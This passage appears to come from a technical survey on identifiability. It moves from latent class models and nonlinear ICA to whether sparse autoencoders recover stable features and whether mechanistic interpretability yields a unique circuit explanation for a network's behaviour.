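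All these results assume that the model has the right number of classes and that observations are independent within a class. With three tests and two classes, we cannot use the data to check the second assumption, because the model has seven parameters and there are only seven probabilities to fit. If two tests both react to some other infection, the model will still usually fit, but with the wrong error rates. A fourth test would give 15 probabilities for nine parameters, which would make a check possible.

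### Nonlinear mixing

ICA's guarantee depends on linear mixing. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the data are an unknown nonlinear function of independent sources, the sources are in general not identifiable.

Non-normal sources no longer help when the mixing function can be anything. For example, take two independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1. Stretch each one so that it becomes a standard normal variable, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and reverse the stretching. The result is again two independent uniform variables, but each depends on both of the originals. A mixing function that first undoes this transformation produces the same data from the new pair as the original function produces from the original pair.

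In the 2010s many researchers still hoped to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each learned variable follows one real factor, such as an object's size or position. They mostly used variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that compress data into a few hidden variables and then reconstruct it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of independent hidden variables with a density has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution that are completely entangled, meaning that each new variable depends on all the original ones. They then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods, six regularization strengths per method and 50 random seeds for each combination. Because the true factors were known, they could score every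 model on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Measures that can be computed without knowing the true factors, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. When settings that did well on one data set were used on another, they did at least as well as a randomly chosen model only 59.3% of the time, even when scored the same way. Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching the goal, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can use, but a researcher would have to know that structure and build it into the method.

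### Using a second observed variable

One kind of useful structure is an extra observed variable u, such as the time or place of a recording, that changes the distribution of the hidden variables but not the way they produce the data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove an identifiability theorem for this case. Their model has n hidden variables that are independent once u is known, each with a density proportional to

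Q(z) · exp(T₁(z)·λ₁(u) + … + T_k(z)·λ_k(u)).

For a normal variable whose mean and variance both depend on u, k is 2 and the functions T are z and z². The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The noise has a characteristic function (the Fourier transform of its density) that is almost never zero, which is true of normal noise.
- The data are f(z) plus this noise, where f never gives the same output for two different settings of the hidden variables.
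- The functions T are differentiable almost everywhere, and no weighted sum of a variable's T functions is zero over any range of values.
- There are nk + 1 values of u, called u₀, u₁ and so on, for which the nk vectors λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), λ(u₂) − λ(u₀), … are linearly independent.

If two such models imply the same distribution of the data at every u, then

T(z) = A·T̃(z̃) + c,

where z and z̃ are the models' hidden variables, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The proof compares the logarithm of the data's density at different values of u. The unknown function f contributes a term that does not depend on u, so subtracting the log density at u₀ removes it and leaves linear equations in T.

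Under further conditions, such as k being at least 2 and f being smooth enough, the data determine the hidden variables except for their order and a separate transformation of each one. McCormick's two toxicologists differed by such a transformation, since one used concentration and the other its logarithm. If the hidden variables are normal and only their means change with u, rotations also remain possible.

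Recovering ten hidden normal variables whose means and variances change with u requires 21 suitable values of u. But no number of values is enough if the variances of two zero-mean variables always rise and fall in proportion. In a simulation with five hidden variables and 40 time segments, Khemakhem and colleagues recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95, while three VAEs that ignored the segments failed. The researchers later withdrew the published paper's claim that the theorem also covered discrete data, because they found an error in that proof.

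### Can anyone check these assumptions?

The fourth assumption is the easiest to examine. An analyst can count the values of u, and the proof shows that if the assumption holds for the true model, it also holds for any other model that fits perfectly. So if the vectors in a well-fitted model are linearly dependent, the assumption may not hold for the true model.

The second assumption is much harder to test. If two hidden states always produce the same image, no collection of images can reveal that there are two. Independence given u also concerns variables that nobody observes. If no model of this form fits the data, at least one of the listed assumptions must be false, but a good fit does not show that they are all true.

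Estimation requires more assumptions. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the theory requires of a VAE in practice: an infinitely flexible network, an approximation that can exactly match the hidden variables' distribution, infinite data, and training that finds the global optimum. Network flexibility and data are always limited, and an analyst can rarely confirm that training found the global optimum.

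### Sparse mechanisms

An action often affects only a few hidden variables, which also helps to recover them. Suppose a robot pushes objects one at a time. A learned variable that mixed the positions of two objects would change when the robot pushed either one, so the learned model would need more links between actions and variables than the true one.

*Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) shows which variables this argument can separate. Suppose the hidden variables do not influence each other over time. If some action affects the true variable zᵢ but not zⱼ, then zᵢ does not depend on the learned version of zⱼ. Pushing each object separately therefore distinguishes the objects. But if every push moves an object both sideways and forwards, the two coordinates of its position can still be mixed with each other.

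The theorem requires the learned model to have no more links than the true one, but the analyst does not know how many links the true one has. It also requires the effects to be varied and strong enough. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien compare these requirements to faithfulness, a common assumption in causal research that real effects do not happen to cancel out. An analyst could test this assumption with data on the hidden variables, but those data are not available.

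### When hidden variables have causes and effects

Recovering the hidden variables does not reveal how they affect each other. If two normally distributed variables are correlated, a model in which the first causes the second fits exactly as well as one in which the second causes the first. Moran and Aragam therefore distinguish statistical identifiability, which concerns the hidden variables and how they produce the data, from causal identifiability, which concerns the causal links between the hidden variables.

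Dong, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Parameter Identifiability of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models*, ask when data can determine the strength of every causal link, including links between hidden variables, if the analyst already knows which links exist. In their simplest example, one hidden variable with variance 1 affects three measurements with strengths a, b and c. The covariances between the measurements are ab, ac and bc, so

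a² = (ab)·(ac)/(bc).

If the covariances are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, then a² is 0.64 and the strengths are either 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 or −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5. This ambiguity is harmless because reversing the signs only changes what the analyst calls the variable, for instance "introversion" instead of "extraversion".

Rotation is the serious problem here too. Dong and colleagues prove that if two hidden variables have the same direct causes and the same direct effects, their link strengths are not identifiable. Link strengths are identifiable if every hidden variable is the only direct cause of at least two other variables and has a direct link to a third, though this condition is not necessary.

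These conditions take the causal diagram as given. A model with no hidden variable, in which the first measurement affects the other two and the second affects the third, can also produce covariances of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. In that model, changing the first measurement would change the others, but in the model with the hidden cause it would not.

In simulations of models that met the conditions, with about 15 variables, three of them hidden, the mean squared error of the better estimator fell from 0.0012 with 2,000 observations to 0.0003 with 10,000. Dong and colleagues also analysed nearly 20,000 responses to a 50-question personality questionnaire and estimated that agreeableness raises extraversion, with a strength of 0.39. They took their results' agreement with earlier psychological research as support for their method. But the data include no interventions, so the analysis does not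 test whether making people more agreeable would make them more extraverted.

### Interventions and finite samples

Researchers can intervene on hidden variables without observing them directly. For example, a drug or a genetic edit may change the activity of a whole group of genes, and biologists can then measure the cells. If each intervention changes only one hidden variable, recovering d hidden variables takes a number of interventions proportional to d.

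Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that the number of interventions needed to recover d hidden variables can be proportional to log d if each intervention fixes several variables at once, even when the researchers do not know which ones. For every pair of variables, some intervention must fix the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Ten interventions can meet this condition for 252 hidden variables, for instance, if each variable is fixed in a different set of five.

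The method assumes that the observed variables x are a linear mix of the hidden variables z, x = Bz. Fixing a hidden variable removes its contribution, so the data vary only along the columns of B for the other variables. The method identifies each column as the single direction in which the data varied in every experiment that left its variable free. Finding the causal links between the hidden variables also requires two datasets without interventions, between which the variance of each variable's hidden noise term changes by a different ratio.

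Lee and colleagues also prove how fast the estimates converge. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in B shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), which is the usual rate and much faster than the worst cases for mixtures with too many components. The only earlier error bound they know of for learning such a model, published in 2024, was n^(−1/4). At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data, rather than 100 times. The guarantee for the causal links is weaker because it covers only links above a minimum strength that grows with d. Doubling the number of hidden variables requires about four times as much data to detect links of the same strength.

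Lee and colleagues describe consistency and finite-sample estimation as poorly understood even for linear models. They cite two related results from 2025, one on approximate identifiability in nonlinear ICA and another that assumes researchers already know how the hidden variables produce the data. Their own theorem assumes no measurement noise and requires each intervention to hold its targets exactly constant. A genetic edit that only reduces a gene's activity would leave some variation in every direction, so the method could not tell which variables the edit had affected.

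## Do sparse autoencoders recover the same features each time?

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for hidden variables inside a neural network. The observed variables are activations, the numbers that one of the network's layers computes while processing an input. The hidden variables are features, such as "this text is about tennis", and many researchers hope that an SAE finds the features the network really uses. An SAE relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active at a time, rather than on independence, as independent component analysis does. Assuming sparsity makes it possible to look for many more features than there are activations.

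### From activations to features

Pythia-160M is a small language model that appears in several of the experiments below. For each word or word fragment, one of its layers produces a list x of 768 activations. An SAE then works in three steps:

1. The encoder computes W(x − b), which gives each of K features a score. K is usually in the thousands.
2. A sparsifying function sets most of the scores to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps the k largest. The result is the code z.
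3. The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and D as a whole is the dictionary.

Training adjusts W, D and b to minimise the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. An older design, the standard SAE, has no fixed k and instead adds a penalty on the size of the code's entries. Neither loss depends on what the features mean or whether the network uses them. Both losses also have many local minima, so training with different random seeds can produce different dictionaries.

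### Agreement and recovery

A method that reliably recovers the true features will find the same ones on every run, so disagreement between runs rules out reliable recovery. But runs can also agree on the wrong features. If two features are always active together and equally strongly, an SAE can represent both with a single direction, their sum, and every run may learn that direction even though neither feature points that way. Ridge regression had the same problem in the farm example, where it gave nearly the same wrong answer on every new sample.

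With synthetic data, researchers choose the true features, so they can measure how closely the learned features match the true ones as well as how closely they match between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, matched each learned direction with one partner and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). With 80 true features and a dictionary of 160, the average similarity to the truth was 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77. The 0.95 covers only the 80 learned features that best match the true ones. The other 80 are spares, many of them near-duplicates, and they differ between runs. In a real network the true features are unknown, so researchers would not know which half to keep.

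### Two studies with different answers

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% were shared.

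Song and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their measure is

(1/K) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|,

where a′ᵢ is the partner of dictionary direction aᵢ under the one-to-one matching that makes the total largest. These are some of their results:

| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.57 |

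The two studies' results differ partly because they measure agreement differently. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.6, the average would be 0.81, but only 60% of the features would count as shared. Unlike Song and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match.

The SAEs in the two studies also seem to differ. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, features with the same partner under both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72 and the others averaged 0.33, so the overall average was below Song and colleagues' 0.82. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduce the overlap. Song and colleagues used half as many features on Pythia-160M, and for each type of SAE they reported the setting with the highest agreement. For TopK, this was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. Song and colleagues' result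 shows that high agreement is possible, but a researcher who chose k for accurate reconstruction could get much lower agreement.

The studies also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older sparsity penalty than with TopK, even at the same level of sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, but their standard SAEs contained many features that were almost never active, which lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on how well the training recipe prevents such features.

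The choice of matching algorithm matters little. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matching features when they paired each feature with its nearest neighbour instead of requiring one-to-one pairs. But an average similarity needs a baseline, because matching selects the most similar pairs, which raises the average even for random directions. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, therefore computes the same average for two random dictionaries.

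In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, with 16 features in eight dimensions, the features learned by a standard SAE had an average similarity of 0.63 to the true features, compared with 0.97 for a TopK SAE. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE had learned almost nothing. Chance similarity is only about 0.14 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so it cannot explain the results on Pythia-160M.

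### Which features change between runs?

Rare features vary most between training runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, average similarity between runs rose from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most common. A rare feature contributes little to the loss, so runs can learn different directions for it and still reach nearly the same loss.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others, where a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

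Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together span a similar subspace in each run, although their individual directions differ. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis and means the unstable features are not simply noise. The subspace is broad, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the full space. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore argues for comparing groups of features and whole dictionaries as well as individual features.

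Unstable features can still look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automatic test, yet the feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others, so a single run misses many interpretable features. Gerasimov and colleagues note that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also produce plausible explanations, so a good explanation is weak evidence that a feature is real.

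Two features can also point in similar directions without playing the same role in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking whether removing each of two matched features has the same effect on the output. In DINOv2, a vision model, a larger share of pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

### One dictionary, two codes

Even if every run learned the same dictionary, the runs could still describe an input differently. Take a dictionary with four features in two dimensions, and a code that may use two of them:

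- France: (1, 0)
- food: (0, 1)
- wine: (0.8, 0.6)
- cheese: (0.6, 0.8)

The input x = (1.4, 1.4) has two equally sparse codes, both with positive entries and no reconstruction error:

1.4·France + 1.4·food = (1.4, 1.4)
1·wine + 1·cheese = (1.4, 1.4).

For the same text, one SAE could have the features "France" and "food" active, and another "wine" and "cheese". Researchers sometimes try to change a model's behaviour by switching off a feature. If they wanted to switch off "wine", they would find it already off in the first SAE.

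Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) generalise this example in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses at most k features and achieves a given accuracy can be replaced by another that is just as accurate but activates different features on some inputs. Two sparse autoencoders can therefore learn the same dictionary and still activate different features on the same input.

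The theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs have such dictionaries. In the proof, all the features lie in a k-dimensional subspace, as the four features above lie in a plane. With k = 40, such a dictionary could not reconstruct 768 varied activations well. Only experiments can show whether real codes are unstable.

### The restricted isometry condition

A dictionary avoids the problem if features that might be confused point in sufficiently different directions. The restricted isometry property makes this precise. It requires a number δ below 1 such that

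(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse vector z. In words, any small group of features must be close enough to perpendicular that the length of a reconstruction is close to the length of its code.

The condition makes codes unique by a short argument. Suppose two codes z and z′ each use at most k features and give the same reconstruction. Their difference h = z − z′ uses at most 2k features, and Dh = 0. If the condition holds for vectors with up to 2k non-zero entries, then (1 − δ)·‖h‖² ≤ 0, so h = 0 and the codes are the same. If each code has a reconstruction error of up to ε, the same reasoning gives

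‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

In the example, h = (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1) is not zero but Dh is, so the dictionary violates the condition.

Checking the condition for a whole dictionary is not feasible. With 4,096 features and k = 40, there are about 10⁹⁶ possible combinations of 40 features. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data, each made up of the features active on either of two observed inputs. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property.

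Their main theorem is that if two SAEs both meet this condition and reconstruct every input to within ε, they have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features. The remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does. The theorem also assumes that the data are bounded, that the active features' values are as accurate as possible and sufficiently varied, and that for every feature, some pair of inputs shares that feature and no other.

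The proof depends on this last assumption. The features active on one input span a flat k-dimensional space. If both SAEs reconstruct accurately, the second must have a set of features that spans nearly the same space. If two inputs share only the "wine" feature, their spaces meet only along the "wine" direction, so the second SAE must have a feature close to that direction.

While formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied values was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The repaired theorem is still of little use for current SAEs, because it applies only if ε is very small. With k = 40 and inputs scaled to length 1, their formula requires errors below 0.01 even in the most favourable case. Their SAEs had mean squared errors of about 0.15 to 0.18 on Pythia-160M, or typical errors of about 0.4.

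### Changing the model

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the TopK SAE. The first lets code entries be negative and keeps the k largest in absolute value, so the dictionary no longer needs separate features for opposite directions. The second adds a penalty to the training loss for violating the isometry condition. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

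They tested the changes on synthetic data and on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and k = 40. "Code overlap" is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one.

| Model | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative entries | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
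| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means two TopK SAEs share about 23 of the 40 active features for a typical input, even though their dictionaries have an average similarity of 0.81. Allowing negative entries raises the number of shared features to about 31. The five-step encoder solves the synthetic problem almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, it reconstructs the activations best but makes the dictionaries and codes less stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that a good optimum is hard to find during training.

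On Pythia-160M, the improvement came from the negative entries, and the penalty reversed part of it. The penalty helped on DINOv2, where it raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. It also helped on Pythia-160M when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a separate search algorithm to find codes for the learned dictionary.

A low penalty does not guarantee that the isometry condition holds. The condition limits the worst distortion that any combination of features can produce, while the penalty averages squared distortions over 80 directions. A combination that cancelled out completely, like the one in the France example, would add only 1/80, or about 0.013, to this average. The penalised SAE averaged 0.114 on Pythia-160M, so it could still contain such combinations.

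Negative entries may also make features harder to interpret. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, require positive entries because the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent a quite different concept. An SAE that uses one feature for both directions is more stable, but that feature may need two unrelated explanations.

### When can an SAE recover the true features?

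Two papers from 2025 prove that SAEs can recover the true features, under quite different conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the activations are a linear mixture of true features, each of which is inactive with probability S, independently of the others. The SAE that minimises the reconstruction loss then recovers the true features exactly if S approaches 1 and no two features' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. If there are as many learned features as true ones, this SAE is also the only optimum, apart from reordering its features.

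A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fail to recover features when several are active at once. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. Their true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activations are (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is actually the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third looks inactive.

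Extreme sparsity prevents this because almost every input has at most one active feature. Real activations are very unlikely to be that sparse. If there were 16,384 features, each active independently on 0.1% of inputs, an average input would have about 16 active features, and only about one in a million would have fewer than two. The condition on angles is even harder to meet, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, so at most 1,536 features could meet this condition.

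Chen and colleagues allow several features to be active at once. They model the activations as X = HV, where the rows of V are the true features and each row of H has only a few non-zero entries, all positive. They prove that, under further conditions, a particular training algorithm reaches the true features by adjusting a bias for each feature to control how often that feature is active. In this respect their result is stronger than that of Cui and colleagues, who describe the best possible SAE without showing that training finds it.

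This model is more realistic, but it is unclear whether real activations fit it. It requires every activation to be an exact sparse mixture, and the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M left about 15 to 18% of the activations' squared length unexplained. A larger dictionary might explain the rest, or the activations might contain structure that no sparse mixture can represent. Chen and colleagues report that an improved variant of their algorithm learned more consistent features than TopK on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. That supports the method, but they could observe only whether runs agreed with each other, not whether they recovered the true features.

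### A testable theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that true features exist and ask what else must then be observable. They assume that a model represents every text as an exact sparse mixture of "atomic" features, whose directions satisfy one side of the restricted isometry condition. If the atomic features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any other dictionary that describes every text exactly must either have more features or use at least twice as many on some texts.

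Real SAEs are too small to contain every atomic feature, so Peng and colleagues also prove a "recovery principle". If an SAE has room for m features, a suitable k and a nearly optimal loss, it approximately recovers every atomic feature whose frequency is well above the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. They assume that no two features always occur together, but a second theorem covers cases where one feature is a subtype of another, as "jazz" is of "music".

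The theory leads to three predictions, which the researchers tested on two models that turn a text into a single vector. Their SAEs had 512 to 131,072 features, and they again counted a similarity of 0.7 as a match.

- Features of small SAEs should survive in larger ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different data should share features. Between 26% and 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.
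- Large SAEs should contain both general features and their subtypes. In tests on spelling, geography and biological species, both were easiest to find in the two largest sizes.

The third prediction is the most distinctive, because earlier work had found that general features split into narrower ones as SAEs grow. Peng and colleagues found cases where a general feature, such as "starts with the letter a", faded in medium-sized SAEs and returned in large ones. But the feature no longer faded when they gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, so the fading may have come from setting k too low.

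The first two results are evidence against the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but the recovery principle only partly explains them. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of m. For the largest SAE, this number is about 360, ignoring constant factors, but far more features matched. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that SAEs recover many more features than the theorem guarantees, and they hope for a stronger proof.

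The theory is also compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less. A larger dictionary can contain more stable features even if they make up a smaller share of the total, because it also has room for many more rare features. Paulo and Belrose's figures fit this pattern, though they come from different models. The smaller dictionary had about 14,000 shared features (42% of 32,768), and the larger had about 39,000 (30% of 131,000).

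## Is there one correct mechanistic explanation of a trained network?

Researchers can read every weight in a trained neural network, record every activation and rerun the network after changing any part of it, whereas in most of the earlier examples nobody could look inside the process that produced the data. But they don't know the explanation, a much simpler account of how the network produces a particular behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such accounts, and its researchers usually want both an algorithm and the place in the network where each step happens. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's tests leave only one explanation for a given behaviour.

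### How to test an explanation

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which a circuit, run without the rest of the network, gives a different output from the whole network:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree)/(all inputs).

Even a perfect circuit, meaning one with zero error, needs an interpretation. Méloux and colleagues train networks to compute logic gates, so an interpretation assigns each neuron a gate, such as AND or OR, and labels each of its activations 0 or 1. The interpretation is consistent if applying each neuron's gate to the labels of its inputs always gives the neuron's own label.

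An invented network shows how one circuit can have several consistent interpretations. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

a = 2x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ + 2x₂
c = (a + b)/3, d = max(0, (a + b)/3 − 1)
output = c − 2d.

| x₁, x₂ | a | b | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
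| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose activations of 2 or more in a and b count as 1. Then a copies x₁, b copies x₂, and the next layer computes OR in c and AND in d. If instead any positive activation counts as 1 in a, but only an activation of 3 counts as 1 in b, then a computes OR, b computes AND, and the next layer copies them. Swapping the roles of a and b gives a third consistent interpretation. All three describe the same perfect circuit but assign OR and AND to different neurons.

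An interchange intervention can help distinguish between candidate algorithms. We run the network on one input, copy a neuron's activation, paste it into a run on another input and record the output. We then make the same swap in the proposed algorithm's variables to predict that output. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps whose results are correctly predicted, and an algorithm with an IIA of 1 is perfectly causally aligned with the network.

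For example, a is 1 on the input (0, 1). Pasting this value into a run on (0, 0) makes the network output 1/3, which rounds to 0. We would expect 0 if a copies x₁, since x₁ is 0 in both inputs, but 1 if a computes OR. Over all 16 possible swaps of a, the copying interpretation predicts the output correctly 14 times and each of the others 11 times. All three interpretations are consistent, but none has an IIA of 1.

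### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers search for explanations in two main ways, which Méloux and colleagues call where-then-what and what-then-where. In the where-then-what strategy, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. In the what-then-where strategy, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that might carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues tried both on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR.

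The network is small enough that Méloux and colleagues could check every possible circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. For the other strategy, they tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 minimal mappings onto the neurons with an IIA of 1, counting nested versions of the same mapping only once. Both algorithms had perfect mappings.

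Some of the 45,543 explanations differ only trivially, because adding a connection that has no effect to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues describe most of them as incompatible, meaning that they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The count excludes any interpretation that spreads one gate over several neurons. Because the researchers checked every circuit, the variety cannot come from a search that ended in different places, as it can with the features of sparse autoencoders.

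They then trained networks of different widths on a range of gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These figures exclude networks for which a search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the largest circuits.

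Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though beyond four gates the change was no longer statistically significant. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease because a network that learns more tasks should have less spare capacity. Large language models have huge numbers of both tasks and neurons, and we cannot tell from these experiments which has the stronger effect.

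Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST data set. They could not check every circuit in the network, so they checked all those in its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the whole network. The resulting circuits all share the layers that process the image, so they are not 3,209 different ways of recognising a digit, but they do show that the problem remains in a larger network trained on real images.

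### Different circuits in language models

Language models are far too large to search exhaustively, but researchers can still look for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a standard task in which GPT-2 should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for a circuit that can do this with every other connection in the network set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

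| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91% and overlaps of 5% to 11%. Searches found different circuits even without the penalty. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy on the names task, but only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

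Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all active during normal operation. Given the last row of the table, I doubt that these mechanisms are independent.

 

Removing circuit A leaves over 90% of circuit B in place, but the remaining network does no better than guessing between the two names. Circuit B may depend on the 96 connections it shares with circuit A, or the rest of the network may outweigh its output. Either way, a circuit that works in isolation need not work as an alternative inside the full network.

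A theorem in the same paper helps explain why such circuits are easy to find. If the contributions of connections roughly add up, so many combinations are possible that very different ones will have nearly the same total. The task only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one, so small differences between totals don't matter. A stricter requirement does narrow the range of circuits. With another search method, circuits trained only to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6.4%, while circuits trained to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word overlapped by at least 34%.

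Chen and colleagues also looked for a core that all the circuits might need. They found a chain of three connections that reaches 86.7% accuracy on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full network leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, so none is essential individually, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, no circuit they found on the full task got above 80% accuracy, although they found good circuits again once they split the sentences by the order of the names. The evidence against a shared core is therefore weaker than the evidence against a unique circuit.

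Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also behave differently. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task in which a short series of words appears twice and the model must predict the word that followed it the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed control group. Using three samples of words for each of these five conditions in each model gave 75 circuits.

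In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in all but the smallest model the circuits for rarer words were larger. But connections that appeared in the circuits for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Comparing circuit diagrams alone could therefore easily mislead someone into concluding that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

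Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples' test data as on its own sample's.

Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the swap replaced the model's entire state at the position where it predicts the next word. That state may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed no matter how the model computed it.

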